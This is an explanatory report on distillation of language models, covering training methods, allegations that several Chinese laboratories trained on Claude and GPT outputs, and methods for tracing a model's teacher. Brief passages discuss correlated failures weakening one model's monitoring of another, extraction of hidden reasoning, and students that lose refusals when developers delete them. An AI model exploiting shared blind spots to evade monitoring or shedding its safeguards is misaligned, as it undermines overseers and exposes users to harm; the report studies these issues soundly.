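# What follower AI models inherit when they are trained on frontier models' outputs

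## What is distillation, and why might it make many AI models less diverse than they look?

Distillation means training one AI model on another model's outputs. The model that produces the outputs is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. AI companies routinely distil their own flagship models into smaller versions that cost less to run. Distilling other companies' models, sometimes under a licence and sometimes against the terms of service, also helps some developers catch up. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a follower is a model whose developer is trying to catch up with it.

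Someone choosing an AI system can pick among models from many companies. If many of those models were distilled from the same few teacher models, they may also share the teachers' mistakes and habits, which would make the choice narrower than it looks.

### How developers make a model, and where another model's outputs can enter

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training changes the weights, which changes these probabilities.

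Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Some developers then add mid-training on material from particular domains, such as code or medical databases. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good answers to given prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), it writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that RL used about 5% of American AI companies'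 computing power in early 2024 and now uses over half.

Another model's outputs can enter at any of these stages. Developers usually use them in SFT or mid-training, as the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. They collect a stronger model's answers to roughly a million prompts and train on those. In RL, the teacher can write the tasks or score the student's attempts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used Claude as such a scorer, though Lambert thinks the number of samples was too small to matter much. A scorer passes on its judgement of what counts as a good answer but not its wording, so in principle the student could inherit errors this way too. Researchers have also had a teacher score the student's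 writing earlier, during mid-training. In *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026), the student continues passages of training text for up to 512 tokens, and a teacher scores the continuations.

### Copied answers, matched probabilities and graded attempts

In the simplest form of distillation, a developer sends prompts to the teacher model and fine-tunes the student model on the answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls this sequence-level distillation and notes that it requires only the teacher's text. That makes it the standard method for proprietary teachers such as GPT-5 or Claude, whose interfaces, according to *SODA* (2026), return only generated text. Distillers particularly want the reasoning that a teacher writes before its answer. Companies usually hide this reasoning, but *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026)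 describes several ways to extract it.

A richer form matches the teacher's token probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the teacher puts 90% on Canberra, 8% on Sydney and the rest elsewhere. A copied answer will most likely contain just the word Canberra. Probability matching gives the student the whole list as its target and minimises

−Σ q(a) log π(a)

where the sum runs over all tokens a, q is the teacher's probability for a token and π is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. A student that reaches this point has learned the right answer, and it has also acquired Sydney as its likeliest wrong one.

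Commercial interfaces do not expose the information this requires, as Lambert notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Text answers can carry the same information, but collecting it that way takes many more queries. In *On-Policy Distillation*, Thinking Machines, a company that sells access to training tools, observes that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. If the teacher is asked the Australian question enough times, about eight answers in a hundred will be Sydney.

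In on-policy distillation, the student writes a complete answer, called a rollout, and the teacher grades it token by token. In the common version, the grade is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives "Sydney" a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 8%, the grade is log(0.08/0.40), or about −1.6, and training makes "Sydney" less likely. Thinking Machines compare copying a teacher to watching a grandmaster, whose games pass through positions that a novice seldom reaches. On-policy distillation is more like having a coach mark every move of the novice's own game.

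It can also take much less computing time than RL. Thinking Machines cite figures from the team behind Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. After an initial round of training on copied answers, RL brought a Qwen3 model to 67.6% on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, in 17,920 hours of chip time. On-policy distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. The comparison assumes the teacher already exists and leaves out the cost of making it.

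In this method, the teacher's probabilities are the only standard of correctness, so the student can inherit the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher itself had put 90% on Sydney, the student's wrong answer would have scored log(0.90/0.40), about +0.8, and training would have reinforced the mistake. Checking against an answer key would have caught it, and developers can add such a check. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes software for this kind of training, allows for a task reward alongside the teacher's grades. But when the teacher grades only the tokens that the student wrote, an alternative that the student almost never produces receives little direct encouragement, as Song and Zheng explain. A teacher's peculiar habit might therefore pass more easily through copied text, where the student is trained on examples of the habit.

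On-policy distillation ordinarily requires access to the teacher's probabilities and a teacher and student that cut text into tokens in the same way. Both requirements are easier to meet with a teacher that the developer owns or can download. But *SimCT* (2026) presents a method for models that cut text differently, and *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents one that doesn't need the probabilities. In the latter, a second network learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student earns reward for answers that this network rates as teacher-like. Restricting access to text alone therefore doesn't fully prevent on-policy distillation.

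### Why anyone wants a second model

A second AI system is useful partly as a check on the first. In April 2026 GitHub added a reviewer called Rubber Duck to its Copilot coding tool. When a Claude model writes the code, a GPT model criticises the plan and the result, and in May GitHub (2026) introduced the reverse pairing. GitHub reasons that a model reviewing its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it. A blind spot is a class of inputs on which a model is systematically wrong or misses a problem. In one case the reviewer flagged that a proposed scheduler would start and immediately exit without running any jobs.

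On a benchmark of difficult programming problems, GitHub found that the pairing closed 74.7% of the gap between Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus. GitHub was testing its own product, however, and gives no result for a second Claude model as reviewer. Some of the gain may therefore come from having any second review, rather than from using a reviewer from a different model family.

People have the same hope when they use one model to watch another for deception or sabotage, or to defend against another model's attacks. The second model helps only where it doesn't fail in the same places as the first. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found many shared failures when it compared language models that grade written work with cheaper models specialised for such decisions. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one specialised model, and combining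 the two kinds of judge brought only small gains.

### The argument

The case for thinking that distillation makes the variety of AI models partly illusory goes as follows.

1. Independent development of a frontier model is so expensive that few organisations can afford it. This is an empirical claim with good support.
2. Distillation supplies a useful part of a frontier model's ability for much less money. This is empirical too, and well supported for particular skills.
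3. Most affordable alternatives therefore descend, at least in part, from a few teachers. This is an empirical claim about the market, and the evidence for it is patchy.
4. Students take over their teachers' flaws along with the ability. Only experiments and measurements on released models can settle whether they do, and how strongly.
5. If all this holds, related models fail together more often than unrelated ones, and several of them give less protection than their number suggests. The size of this effect also needs measurement, because inheritance could be real and still too weak to matter.

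The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. It also cites a reported $10,000 for fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on the outputs of another DeepSeek model, but the two figures are hard to compare, mainly because the second excludes pretraining. A small DeepSeek model may better illustrate the benefit of distillation. The Hindustan Times reports that its score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Distillation reduces the cost of the later stages of training, but a follower still needs a base model, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

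The claim about a few teachers is harder to assess because the public evidence consists of individual cases, which don't show what share of the market they represent. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing on Claude through 16 million exchanges. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that two competing followers both relied heavily on one OpenAI model, which would fit the claim. But the founder of ByteDance told his staff in July that the company would not distil to improve its models. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that open projects have had trouble replacing smaller teachers with stronger ones. Lambert's points weaken the idea that all follower models learn from frontier models, but models could still lack variety if many developers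 train on one popular set of answers from a mid-sized open model, because they would share a teacher.

People also disagree about how much of a follower comes from its teacher. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap between Chinese and American models, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less influential as developers use more RL, because in RL a model learns largely from its own attempts. If he is right, followers could differ more from their teachers than the word "descend" suggests.

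Researchers who work on distillation take seriously the possibility that it transfers flaws. In its statement of broader impacts, *SimCT* warns that stronger distillation can transfer biases, unsafe responses and hallucinations. The transfer might be incomplete, partly because developers can filter the teacher's answers. *SimCT* generated several teacher answers to each prompt and selected one using criteria that included correctness. Such a filter removes mistakes that a program can detect but is much less effective against mistakes that nobody knows how to check for.

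Models also resemble each other without any known distillation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate across models, and more strongly among accurate models and those with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that mistakes become more similar as capability rises. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) finds that leading models from different developers often give very similar responses even to questions with no single right answer. To attribute shared failures to distillation, researchers therefore need to show that a follower and its teacher fail together more than two comparable models without that connection would. And if unrelated models already make most of the same mistakes, distillation can reduce their diversity less.

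### Errors, dispositions and safeguards

One kind of flaw a student might inherit is an error, meaning a wrong answer or a faulty piece of reasoning. Thinking Machines give the example of a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because the ice melts. A small student model treated it as pure arithmetic, but its teacher accounted for the melting and could correct it. A teacher that made the same mistake would have supplied worked solutions that ignored the melting, and its students might have learned to solve such puzzles in the same way.

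A disposition is a tendency that shows across many situations. For example, an assistant might praise a weak business plan because it praises most things that users show it. Each sentence of the praise may be true, so a filter for correctness could let all of it through. The closest everyday example among released models is that some Chinese models occasionally introduce themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Lambert attributes this to next-token training, in which a model learns clusters of tokens that then reappear in its answers. This suggests that a model can pick up a habit without anybody wanting it to, though copying a name is very different from copying flattery or deceit. A student model can also pick up its teacher's dispositions without making the same errors. Thinking Machines cite earlier research by Gudibande and colleagues in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence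 but not necessarily its accuracy.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a system from helping with harmful requests, such as explaining how to make a poisonous gas at home. With safeguards, the worry is that the student will fail to inherit them. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain its safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum makes a similar claim about models that copy coding skills. Both organizations have an interest in the matter, and their documents report no tests of these claims.

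The claim is plausible for a filter outside the teacher model that blocks harmful requests or answers, because copying the model's answers does not copy the filter. But a tendency to refuse that was trained into the teacher is a disposition, like flattery, and could pass to a student whose training data contains enough refusals. A student's developer who asks the teacher only for programming help will collect few refusals, and one who doesn't want them can delete any that appear.

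## Which followers have trained on frontier outputs, and how can outsiders tell?

Most public claims about who trains on whose outputs come from the companies that own the teacher models. These companies can see the requests sent to their systems, so they have evidence that nobody else has, but they also compete with the firms they accuse. A few developers name the teacher models they used. For the rest, outsiders have to infer the teacher from what the model writes.

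### What American companies and agencies allege

In a February 2026 letter to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' outputs for distillation, according to a Reuters report in The News. The alleged purpose was to train the next generation of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model (Taipei Times, 2026, carrying a Bloomberg report). DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters. Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to written testimony to Congress by the policy analyst Yusuf Mahmood. ASIS International reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote a memo accusing foreign actors, and naming China, of running distillation campaigns.

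Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of training on its models' outputs, citing 16 million exchanges. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In September, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* extended the accusation to seven laboratories (Anthropic, 2026).

| Laboratory | February account | September account | Main use alleged in September |
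|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million exchanges, May to July | fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July | Claude's written reasoning as training data |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Claude's written reasoning as training data |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | cleaning collected reasoning, grading answers |
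| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | data for SFT and RL |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | collecting other people's exchanges with Claude |
| SenseTime | not named | no count | transcripts bought from data vendors |

The counts don't rank the laboratories by how much they distilled, because the periods range from two weeks to three months and not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in one ten-day period and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software. The counts can also miss training data, as the SenseTime case illustrates, because a laboratory that buys transcripts can train on a great deal of Claude's output without sending Claude any requests.

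Nobody outside Anthropic has checked its numbers. In *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the American policy group SCSP lists an earlier Anthropic figure of 28.8 million exchanges for Alibaba, but warns that such figures are a provider's allegations, not independently verified counts. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the numbers. Its February post argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a restriction Anthropic has long supported.

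Still, some details would be hard to explain as ordinary use. Anthropic says it matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's requests before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Request logs like these are direct evidence that a laboratory collected answers, but only indirect evidence of what it then did with them.

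The alleged purposes of the campaigns also affect what followers might inherit. All three campaigns in the February account sought skills, chiefly coding, tool use and multi-step tasks. But Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from such topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's text to train in a disposition that DeepSeek chose, so training on Claude's text doesn't necessarily mean copying Claude's default behavior.

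Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved exchanges for training. It reports almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. If this happened, anyone who tested "Kimi" through Moonshot's service at the time may have been testing Claude, and a resemblance between the two would not be evidence of what Kimi had learned. When a developer publishes a model's weights, testers can avoid this problem by running the model themselves.

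The American government made its own accusation on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. It also lists each firm's alleged teachers, which include Claude models for all six firms and GPT models for five. If the lists are right, they are the best public support for the idea that many followers share a few teachers, though most of the firms drew on several at once.

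The agencies' use of "core" is an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate how badly a firm wanted the answers but not how much they contributed to its model. Their lists also include at least one model that doesn't fit the stated dates. They say that DeepSeek distilled twelve models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The original R1 therefore can't have learned from GPT-5, though later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain the listing.

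The agencies' account also doesn't fully match Anthropic's. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, and the attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. The agencies may have had other evidence.

China rejected the advisory the next day. The Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless, described distillation as common practice, and said American companies' own reports reveal that they extensively distil Chinese models. Its statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), does not discuss any particular company or model. AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reports that the Foreign Ministry spoke of "unfounded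 accusations or smears", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP.

Several followers probably collected very large numbers of answers from American models. It is far less certain which of their released models learned from those answers, and how much.

### Developers who name their teachers

Open research projects often say where their training data came from. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) mentions several cases. The Allen Institute for AI, in the United States, fine-tuned its open model OLMo 2 on answers from GPT-4o. The instruction data for Dream-7B, which generates text differently from most language models, included answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used reasoning written by two Chinese open models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.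 This is one instance of what the Commerce Ministry described, though the Allen Institute is a non-profit and used models that anyone may download.

DeepSeek has also openly distilled R1. It made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Alibaba's mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on R1's answers. The result has two parent models, since its starting weights came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its training data came from R1. A model's lineage includes both parents, and a test that detects one may miss the other.

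Other groups then built on the student. Jang and colleagues examined twelve public models derived from it and a smaller sibling. The makers of ten trained them further with rewards or self-play and added no new answers from R1, while the makers of the other two used more of R1's answers. Every link in this chain is public. The American agencies allege a further link, that R1 itself learned from GPT and Claude models. If they are right, the twelve models also descend from American models that their makers may never have queried, and Olmo 3 would have the same ancestors through R1.

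### Identity slips and resemblance to GPT-4o

The oldest clue is a model that gives the wrong name when asked what it is. Lee, Zhou and colleagues turned this into a test in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (January 2025). They listed facts about each model's identity and prepared 50 prompts that ask a model about itself. An automatic tool then repeatedly rewrote the prompts to get past whatever the model had learned to say about its maker. GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the facts, and the tool used the prompts that produced contradictions to generate the next round. The strict score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known system or another company's product.

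DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.25 on the strict version, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave almost no suspicious answers. This difference is weak evidence of distillation, because the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored higher than DeepSeek-V3, at 0.288. Lee and colleagues took the high scores of base models to mean that distillation happens early in training. Text from the web explains the scores at least as well, because by 2024 the web contained many pages written by ChatGPT, and base models have not yet been trained to give their own names.

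Teaching a model its name also hides evidence that it was trained on another model's outputs. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.211 and the fine-tuned version scored 0.000. A heavily distilled model can therefore pass an identity test, and a model can misidentify itself even if its developer never queried ChatGPT.

The same team also measured how closely models' answers resemble GPT-4o's, using a judge model to score similarity in style, logical structure and content from 1 to 5. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Alibaba's Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. To check the measure, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three.

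This check shows that copying raises the score when a model is trained and tested on the same data. A high score could still have another cause, because two good solutions to a mathematics problem will resemble each other whoever wrote them. The measure doesn't include an estimate of how similar two unrelated models would be.

### Grammar that survives further training

SCOUT, a method from Jang and colleagues, supplies such an estimate. A tester sends the same prompts to the suspected student and to a pool of candidate teachers. Software replaces each word in the answers with its part of speech, so that "the model answers quickly" becomes determiner, noun, verb, adverb. This removes most of the subject matter and leaves the sentence structure. The tester counts every run of three to five tags and averages the counts over all of a candidate's answers to get that candidate's profile. The tester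 then drops the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates.

The student's answers will lie at some distance from each profile, but raw distances mislead, because some models write in a way that is close to everyone. SCOUT therefore asks whether the student is closer to a candidate than the other candidates are:

Z(S,T) = (1/N) Σ [δᵢ(S,T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T)

Here δᵢ(S,T) is the distance between student S's answer to prompt i and teacher T's profile, μᵢ(T) is the average distance of the other candidates from T on that prompt, σ(T) is the spread of those distances, and N is the number of prompts. The T with the lowest Z is the most likely teacher.

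Suppose a student's distance is 0.30 from teacher A and 0.35 from teacher B, while the other candidates average 0.32 from A and 0.50 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. The student's scores are then −0.4 for A and −3 for B. These scores point to B even though the student is closer to A, because the other candidates are about as close to A as the student is but much farther from B. When the best two scores are nearly equal, the tester can decline to name a teacher.

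Jang and colleagues tried this on the twelve descendants of R1's students. SCOUT picked R1 for all twelve, both with mathematical prompts and with ordinary conversation, but not for the two Alibaba models that had supplied the weights. An earlier method that also uses parts of speech picked R1 for nine of the twelve with mathematics and only one with conversation. In a separate experiment, the team trained small students on known teachers and tested them right after training. SCOUT identified the teacher for 18 of 19 students trained on mathematics and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the pool, SCOUT picked none of the remaining models.

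Lambert expects RL to make followers less dependent on their teachers, yet most of these descendants had gone through reward-based training or self-play with no new R1 text and still showed R1's sentence patterns. Across thirteen other public training histories, involving five teachers, the teacher's pattern appeared at distillation and remained at every later stage the researchers checked. A teacher's phrasing can therefore survive later training, but shared mistakes may not, because RL puts much more pressure on wrong answers than on sentence structure.

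SCOUT's results call for caution when a company denies having trained on another model's outputs. In the test on the twelve descendants, the tester chose from ten candidates that included R1, but someone auditing a secretive developer can't be sure the true teacher is among the candidates. Exact identification also became much less reliable when Jang and colleagues added closely related models to the pool. This is a problem in practice because teachers on the market have sibling models and students of their own. The experiments also showed that later fine-tuning can make an earlier teacher impossible to identify, so a negative result doesn't clear a developer.

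SCOUT corrects for the style that all candidates share, but web text can still cause false matches. If a model has absorbed one teacher's style from pages posted online, its answers may point to that teacher just as they would after deliberate distillation.

### Favourite numbers

Much shorter answers can also identify a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) gave 165 models ten tasks with one-word answers, such as picking a random number, colour, animal or city. He used four languages and repeated most tasks 30 times. Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and their biases differ from model to model. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, Claude Sonnet 5 most often gave 47, and Llama 3.3 most often gave 53. The whole survey cost $34.44.

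Bruckner compared how often models gave each answer, using a distance that is 0 when two models answer identically and 1 when their answers never overlap. He then assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour. This was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance, so the fingerprint clearly carries information about descent, though it often picks the wrong family.

"Family" here means documented descent from a base model, as with the many models built on Llama, not having the same teacher. One of Bruckner's most striking finds was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own. Its distance from an open Qwen model was 0.141, about the same as the 0.140 that typically separates two halves of a single model's answers. That is what one would expect if Palmyra were running Qwen's weights, or something very near them, so distillation isn't needed to explain the result.

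Other cases are harder to interpret. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro grouped with the Qwen models, although Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of distilling Claude. Both could be true, since a model can start with habits from one source and later be trained on another. Heavy later training can also erase the signs of a model's origin completely. Nvidia's Nemotron Super is documented as a descendant of Llama 3.3, but it was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

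The commercial service delivering a model can also affect the model's fingerprint and mislead the tester. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the answers differed more than those of some pairs of distinct models. Possible causes include compressed weights, a different version, or another model substituted without notice.

### Shared training text can look like shared ancestry

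In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) provide the most direct evidence about the web-text problem. They gave 32 open models 250 unfinished statements about geography, history, code and other subjects, and recorded each model's 20 most probable next tokens. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens that appeared in both lists by the number that appeared in at least one. Two lists of 20 with ten tokens in common score 10/30, or about 0.33. They then subtracted the overlap between the two models' lists for different statements, because some words are common everywhere.

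After this correction, the average similarity was 0.17 between models with no documented relationship and 0.33 between fine-tuned models and their known bases. It was 0.35 among the Pythia research models, which share no weights because their makers trained each one separately on the same text. Models that other organisations had trained on that text also resembled Pythia strongly, even when they used a different tokenizer or a different kind of network.

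Similar pretraining can therefore affect this test as strongly as inherited weights. Two followers could look related because their developers downloaded much the same web data, including the same pages of chatbot output. That would still reduce variety among models, but not through distillation as the American companies use the term.

Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the base model whose weights each of five R1-distilled students had started from. They ranked 33 other models by similarity to each student. The true base came first for one student and second for the other four. For two of those four, the top-ranked model was an assistant version that Alibaba or Meta had made from the same base. A student distilled from R1 can thus look like an ordinary assistant because they share a base model, even though they were then trained differently.

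Another student most closely matched a second R1 student built on a different Qwen model. The two shared a teacher, but both also began as Qwen models, and the comparison can't separate these influences. Researchers would need students of one teacher built on unrelated bases, as well as students of different teachers built on the same base. Jang and colleagues arranged their small controlled students in roughly this way, and the students' grammar grouped them by teacher across different bases. Nobody has comparable control over the models that companies release.

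### How much of a follower comes from its teacher?

None of these methods estimates what share of a follower's training the teacher's outputs make up. SCOUT can indicate that R1 probably taught a model, but a low score doesn't measure that share. A small amount of fine-tuning at the end of training might leave a clearer mark on the follower's sentences than a much larger amount early on.

The published counts don't show how much of a follower comes from its teacher either. The NSA, CISA and FBI report billions of tokens across six companies. Developers pretrain large models on trillions, so the teachers' contribution would be tiny by volume even if the companies used every token. But SFT uses far less text than pretraining, and a teacher might have written nearly all of it. DeepSeek's own small student made its large gain in mathematics with only 800,000 examples. Anthropic says its research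 found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the accused laboratories collected. These results are evidence that the laboratories had enough material to improve their models, but they don't show that the material did improve them.

Outsiders can't tell from benchmark scores how much of a model's improvement came from distillation and how much from the laboratory's own engineering, as SCSP points out. A developer could find out by training the same base model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. The accused companies could run that comparison, but they have little reason to publish it.

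It is also unclear how far different followers learned from the same answers, since nobody has published an estimate of how much their training sets overlap. That overlap may matter more for variety among followers than the share of frontier outputs in any one follower's training data. Laboratories that buy the same transcripts get the same sample of Claude's behaviour, while those that ask it different questions get different samples. Anthropic says that resellers save their users' exchanges and sell them to laboratories, and a file of transcripts can be sold more than once.

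## Does a student learn its teacher's mistakes?

Suppose a teacher model estimates house prices and always adds an error b to the true price. A developer trains a student on these estimates by least squares, meaning that training makes the average squared gap between the student's predictions and its targets as small as possible. For houses of one kind, the best prediction by this standard is the average of the targets. If the targets also contain random noise with standard deviation σ, and the student sees n of them, its expected squared error is

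b² + σ²/n

Suppose the teacher's bias b is 10 and the noise σ is 30, both in thousands of dollars. The student's squared error is 100 + 100 with 9 examples, 100 + 1 with 900, and 100 + 0.01 with 90,000. More data removes almost all the noise but leaves the student $10,000 too high, like its teacher.

Now suppose the developer replaces a share a of the targets with true prices. If f is the true price and s is the student's prediction, training minimises

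(1 − a)(s − f − b)² + a(s − f)²

which is smallest at s = f + (1 − a)b. Correcting a quarter of the targets brings the error down to $7,500, and correcting nine tenths of them still leaves $1,000.

Several of the assumptions behind this calculation do not hold for language models. For example, language models choose between tokens instead of averaging numbers. Suppose a teacher always names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the developer corrects a fraction a of those answers. A student that fits the data will give Sydney a probability of 1 − a, which is the same formula. But someone who sees only the student's most likely answer will always see Sydney if a is below one half and never see it if a is above one half.

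The calculation also assumes that corrections are spread evenly over all the houses. Developers can correct arithmetic far more easily than legal advice, so a student might lose its teacher's errors in arithmetic but keep all of its errors in law. The calculation further assumes a student that starts with no beliefs and fits its targets perfectly. A real student has already learned much in pretraining, may be too small to reproduce the teacher's pattern of errors, and stops training before the fit is perfect.

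### Using a biased teacher without copying it

The error b remains because the student copies the teacher's answers. *Residual-as-Teacher* (Yamamoto and Wainwright, 2026) proposes using the teacher to estimate the student's errors instead. This requires some examples with known answers. The developer trains the teacher on them to predict the student's errors, corrects the student by the predicted amounts, and repeats both steps.

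For example, imagine a teacher that estimates any quantity at 90% of its true value. It values a $200,000 house at $180,000, and a student that copies it stays at $180,000. If the teacher instead learns the student's remaining error of $20,000, it estimates $18,000, which brings the student to $198,000. The next round brings it to $199,800. The teachers that Yamamoto and Wainwright study have roughly this kind of bias, because they smooth the data too heavily or are too simple to fit it. The method would not help with a teacher that added $10,000 to every estimate, since it would misjudge the student's error by the same $10,000.

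For least squares, Yamamoto and Wainwright bound the distance between the trained student and the best student of its type by a noise term plus a bias term. When the student copies the teacher directly, the bias term measures how much the teacher distorts the whole function the teacher has to learn. Their method limits this to the teacher's distortion of the part the student still misses, including anything no student of its type could represent.

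They also construct a family of problems in which a copying student's error stays above a fixed constant at every sample size, however the developer tunes the student. On the same problems, their method's error shrinks at the best worst-case rate any method can achieve. In one version, the bound on that error shrinks as n^(−2/3), so a thousand times more data makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

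This proves that such problems exist, but not that they are common. When Yamamoto and Wainwright tried both methods on pixelated and warped photographs, direct copying did slightly better under mild corruption, and their own method did better only when the corruption was more severe. On the warped photographs, their method's advantage was much clearer with the more biased of two teachers.

Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, extend the idea to models that write text token by token. In their setting, the developer can check answers to one set of prompts but wants a student that does well on another set, where checking is too expensive. Their procedure, IterCaL, uses the checks to adjust a copy of the teacher, then trains the student on the adjusted copy's outputs.

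They use a small example to show why the adjustment is needed. A judge model gives yes-or-no verdicts on eight questions, which fall into two groups of four. The student can't tell the questions within a group apart, so it gives them all the same probability of "yes". Under a penalty for straying from pretrained behaviour, the best student would use 62% for one group and 50% for the other. The teacher behaves ideally on six questions and leans slightly towards "yes" on the other two, one of which should be "no". A student that copies it ends at 58% and 57%, and more training doesn't help.

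This happens even though the teacher outscores every possible student. The copying student is only slightly less accurate than the best possible student, giving the right verdict 51.9% of the time rather than 53.1%. The example shows that a stronger teacher can leave a student with a permanent error, but it gives little evidence of how large such errors usually are.

Hu and colleagues prove that IterCaL approaches the best student, both in this example and more generally. Its expected shortfall after T checks is at most a constant times (T + 1)^(−1/4), so halving this bound takes about sixteen times as many checks. The proof assumes that the same adjustment corrects the teacher's errors on both sets of prompts. That is plausible if both sets are arithmetic, but much less so if the developer checks arithmetic and wants good legal advice. If the assumption holds only roughly, an error remains,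 and the bound on it grows with the length of the answer. Hu and colleagues leave experiments on language models to future work.

### Students with the same score and different mistakes

Older experiments on image classifiers suggested that students often fail to copy their teachers. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. One simple measure of fidelity is how often the two models give the same top answer.

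In the easiest case tested, the student copied its teacher almost perfectly. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 handwritten digits, and it classified about 85% of new digits correctly. The student, an identical network trained on the teacher's predictions for a very large set of images, agreed with it on over 99% of test digits. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15% of them, the student must have repeated more than nine in ten of its mistakes.

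On a harder task, in which a larger network sorted photographs into 100 categories, agreement was far below 99%, even though teacher and student again had identical designs. When the training set was small, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only if it did not copy some of the teacher's mistakes. Adding data raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy. Stanton and colleagues ruled out a lack of capacity as the cause, because the student was as large as the teacher. They identify difficulties in optimisation as a key reason, because training did not find the settings that would have matched the teacher.

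Any two accurate models will agree to some extent, even if neither copied the other. To account for this, Stanton and colleagues proposed distilling a second student from an independent teacher. If the original teacher agrees with both students equally often, the agreement comes from shared accuracy and not from distillation.

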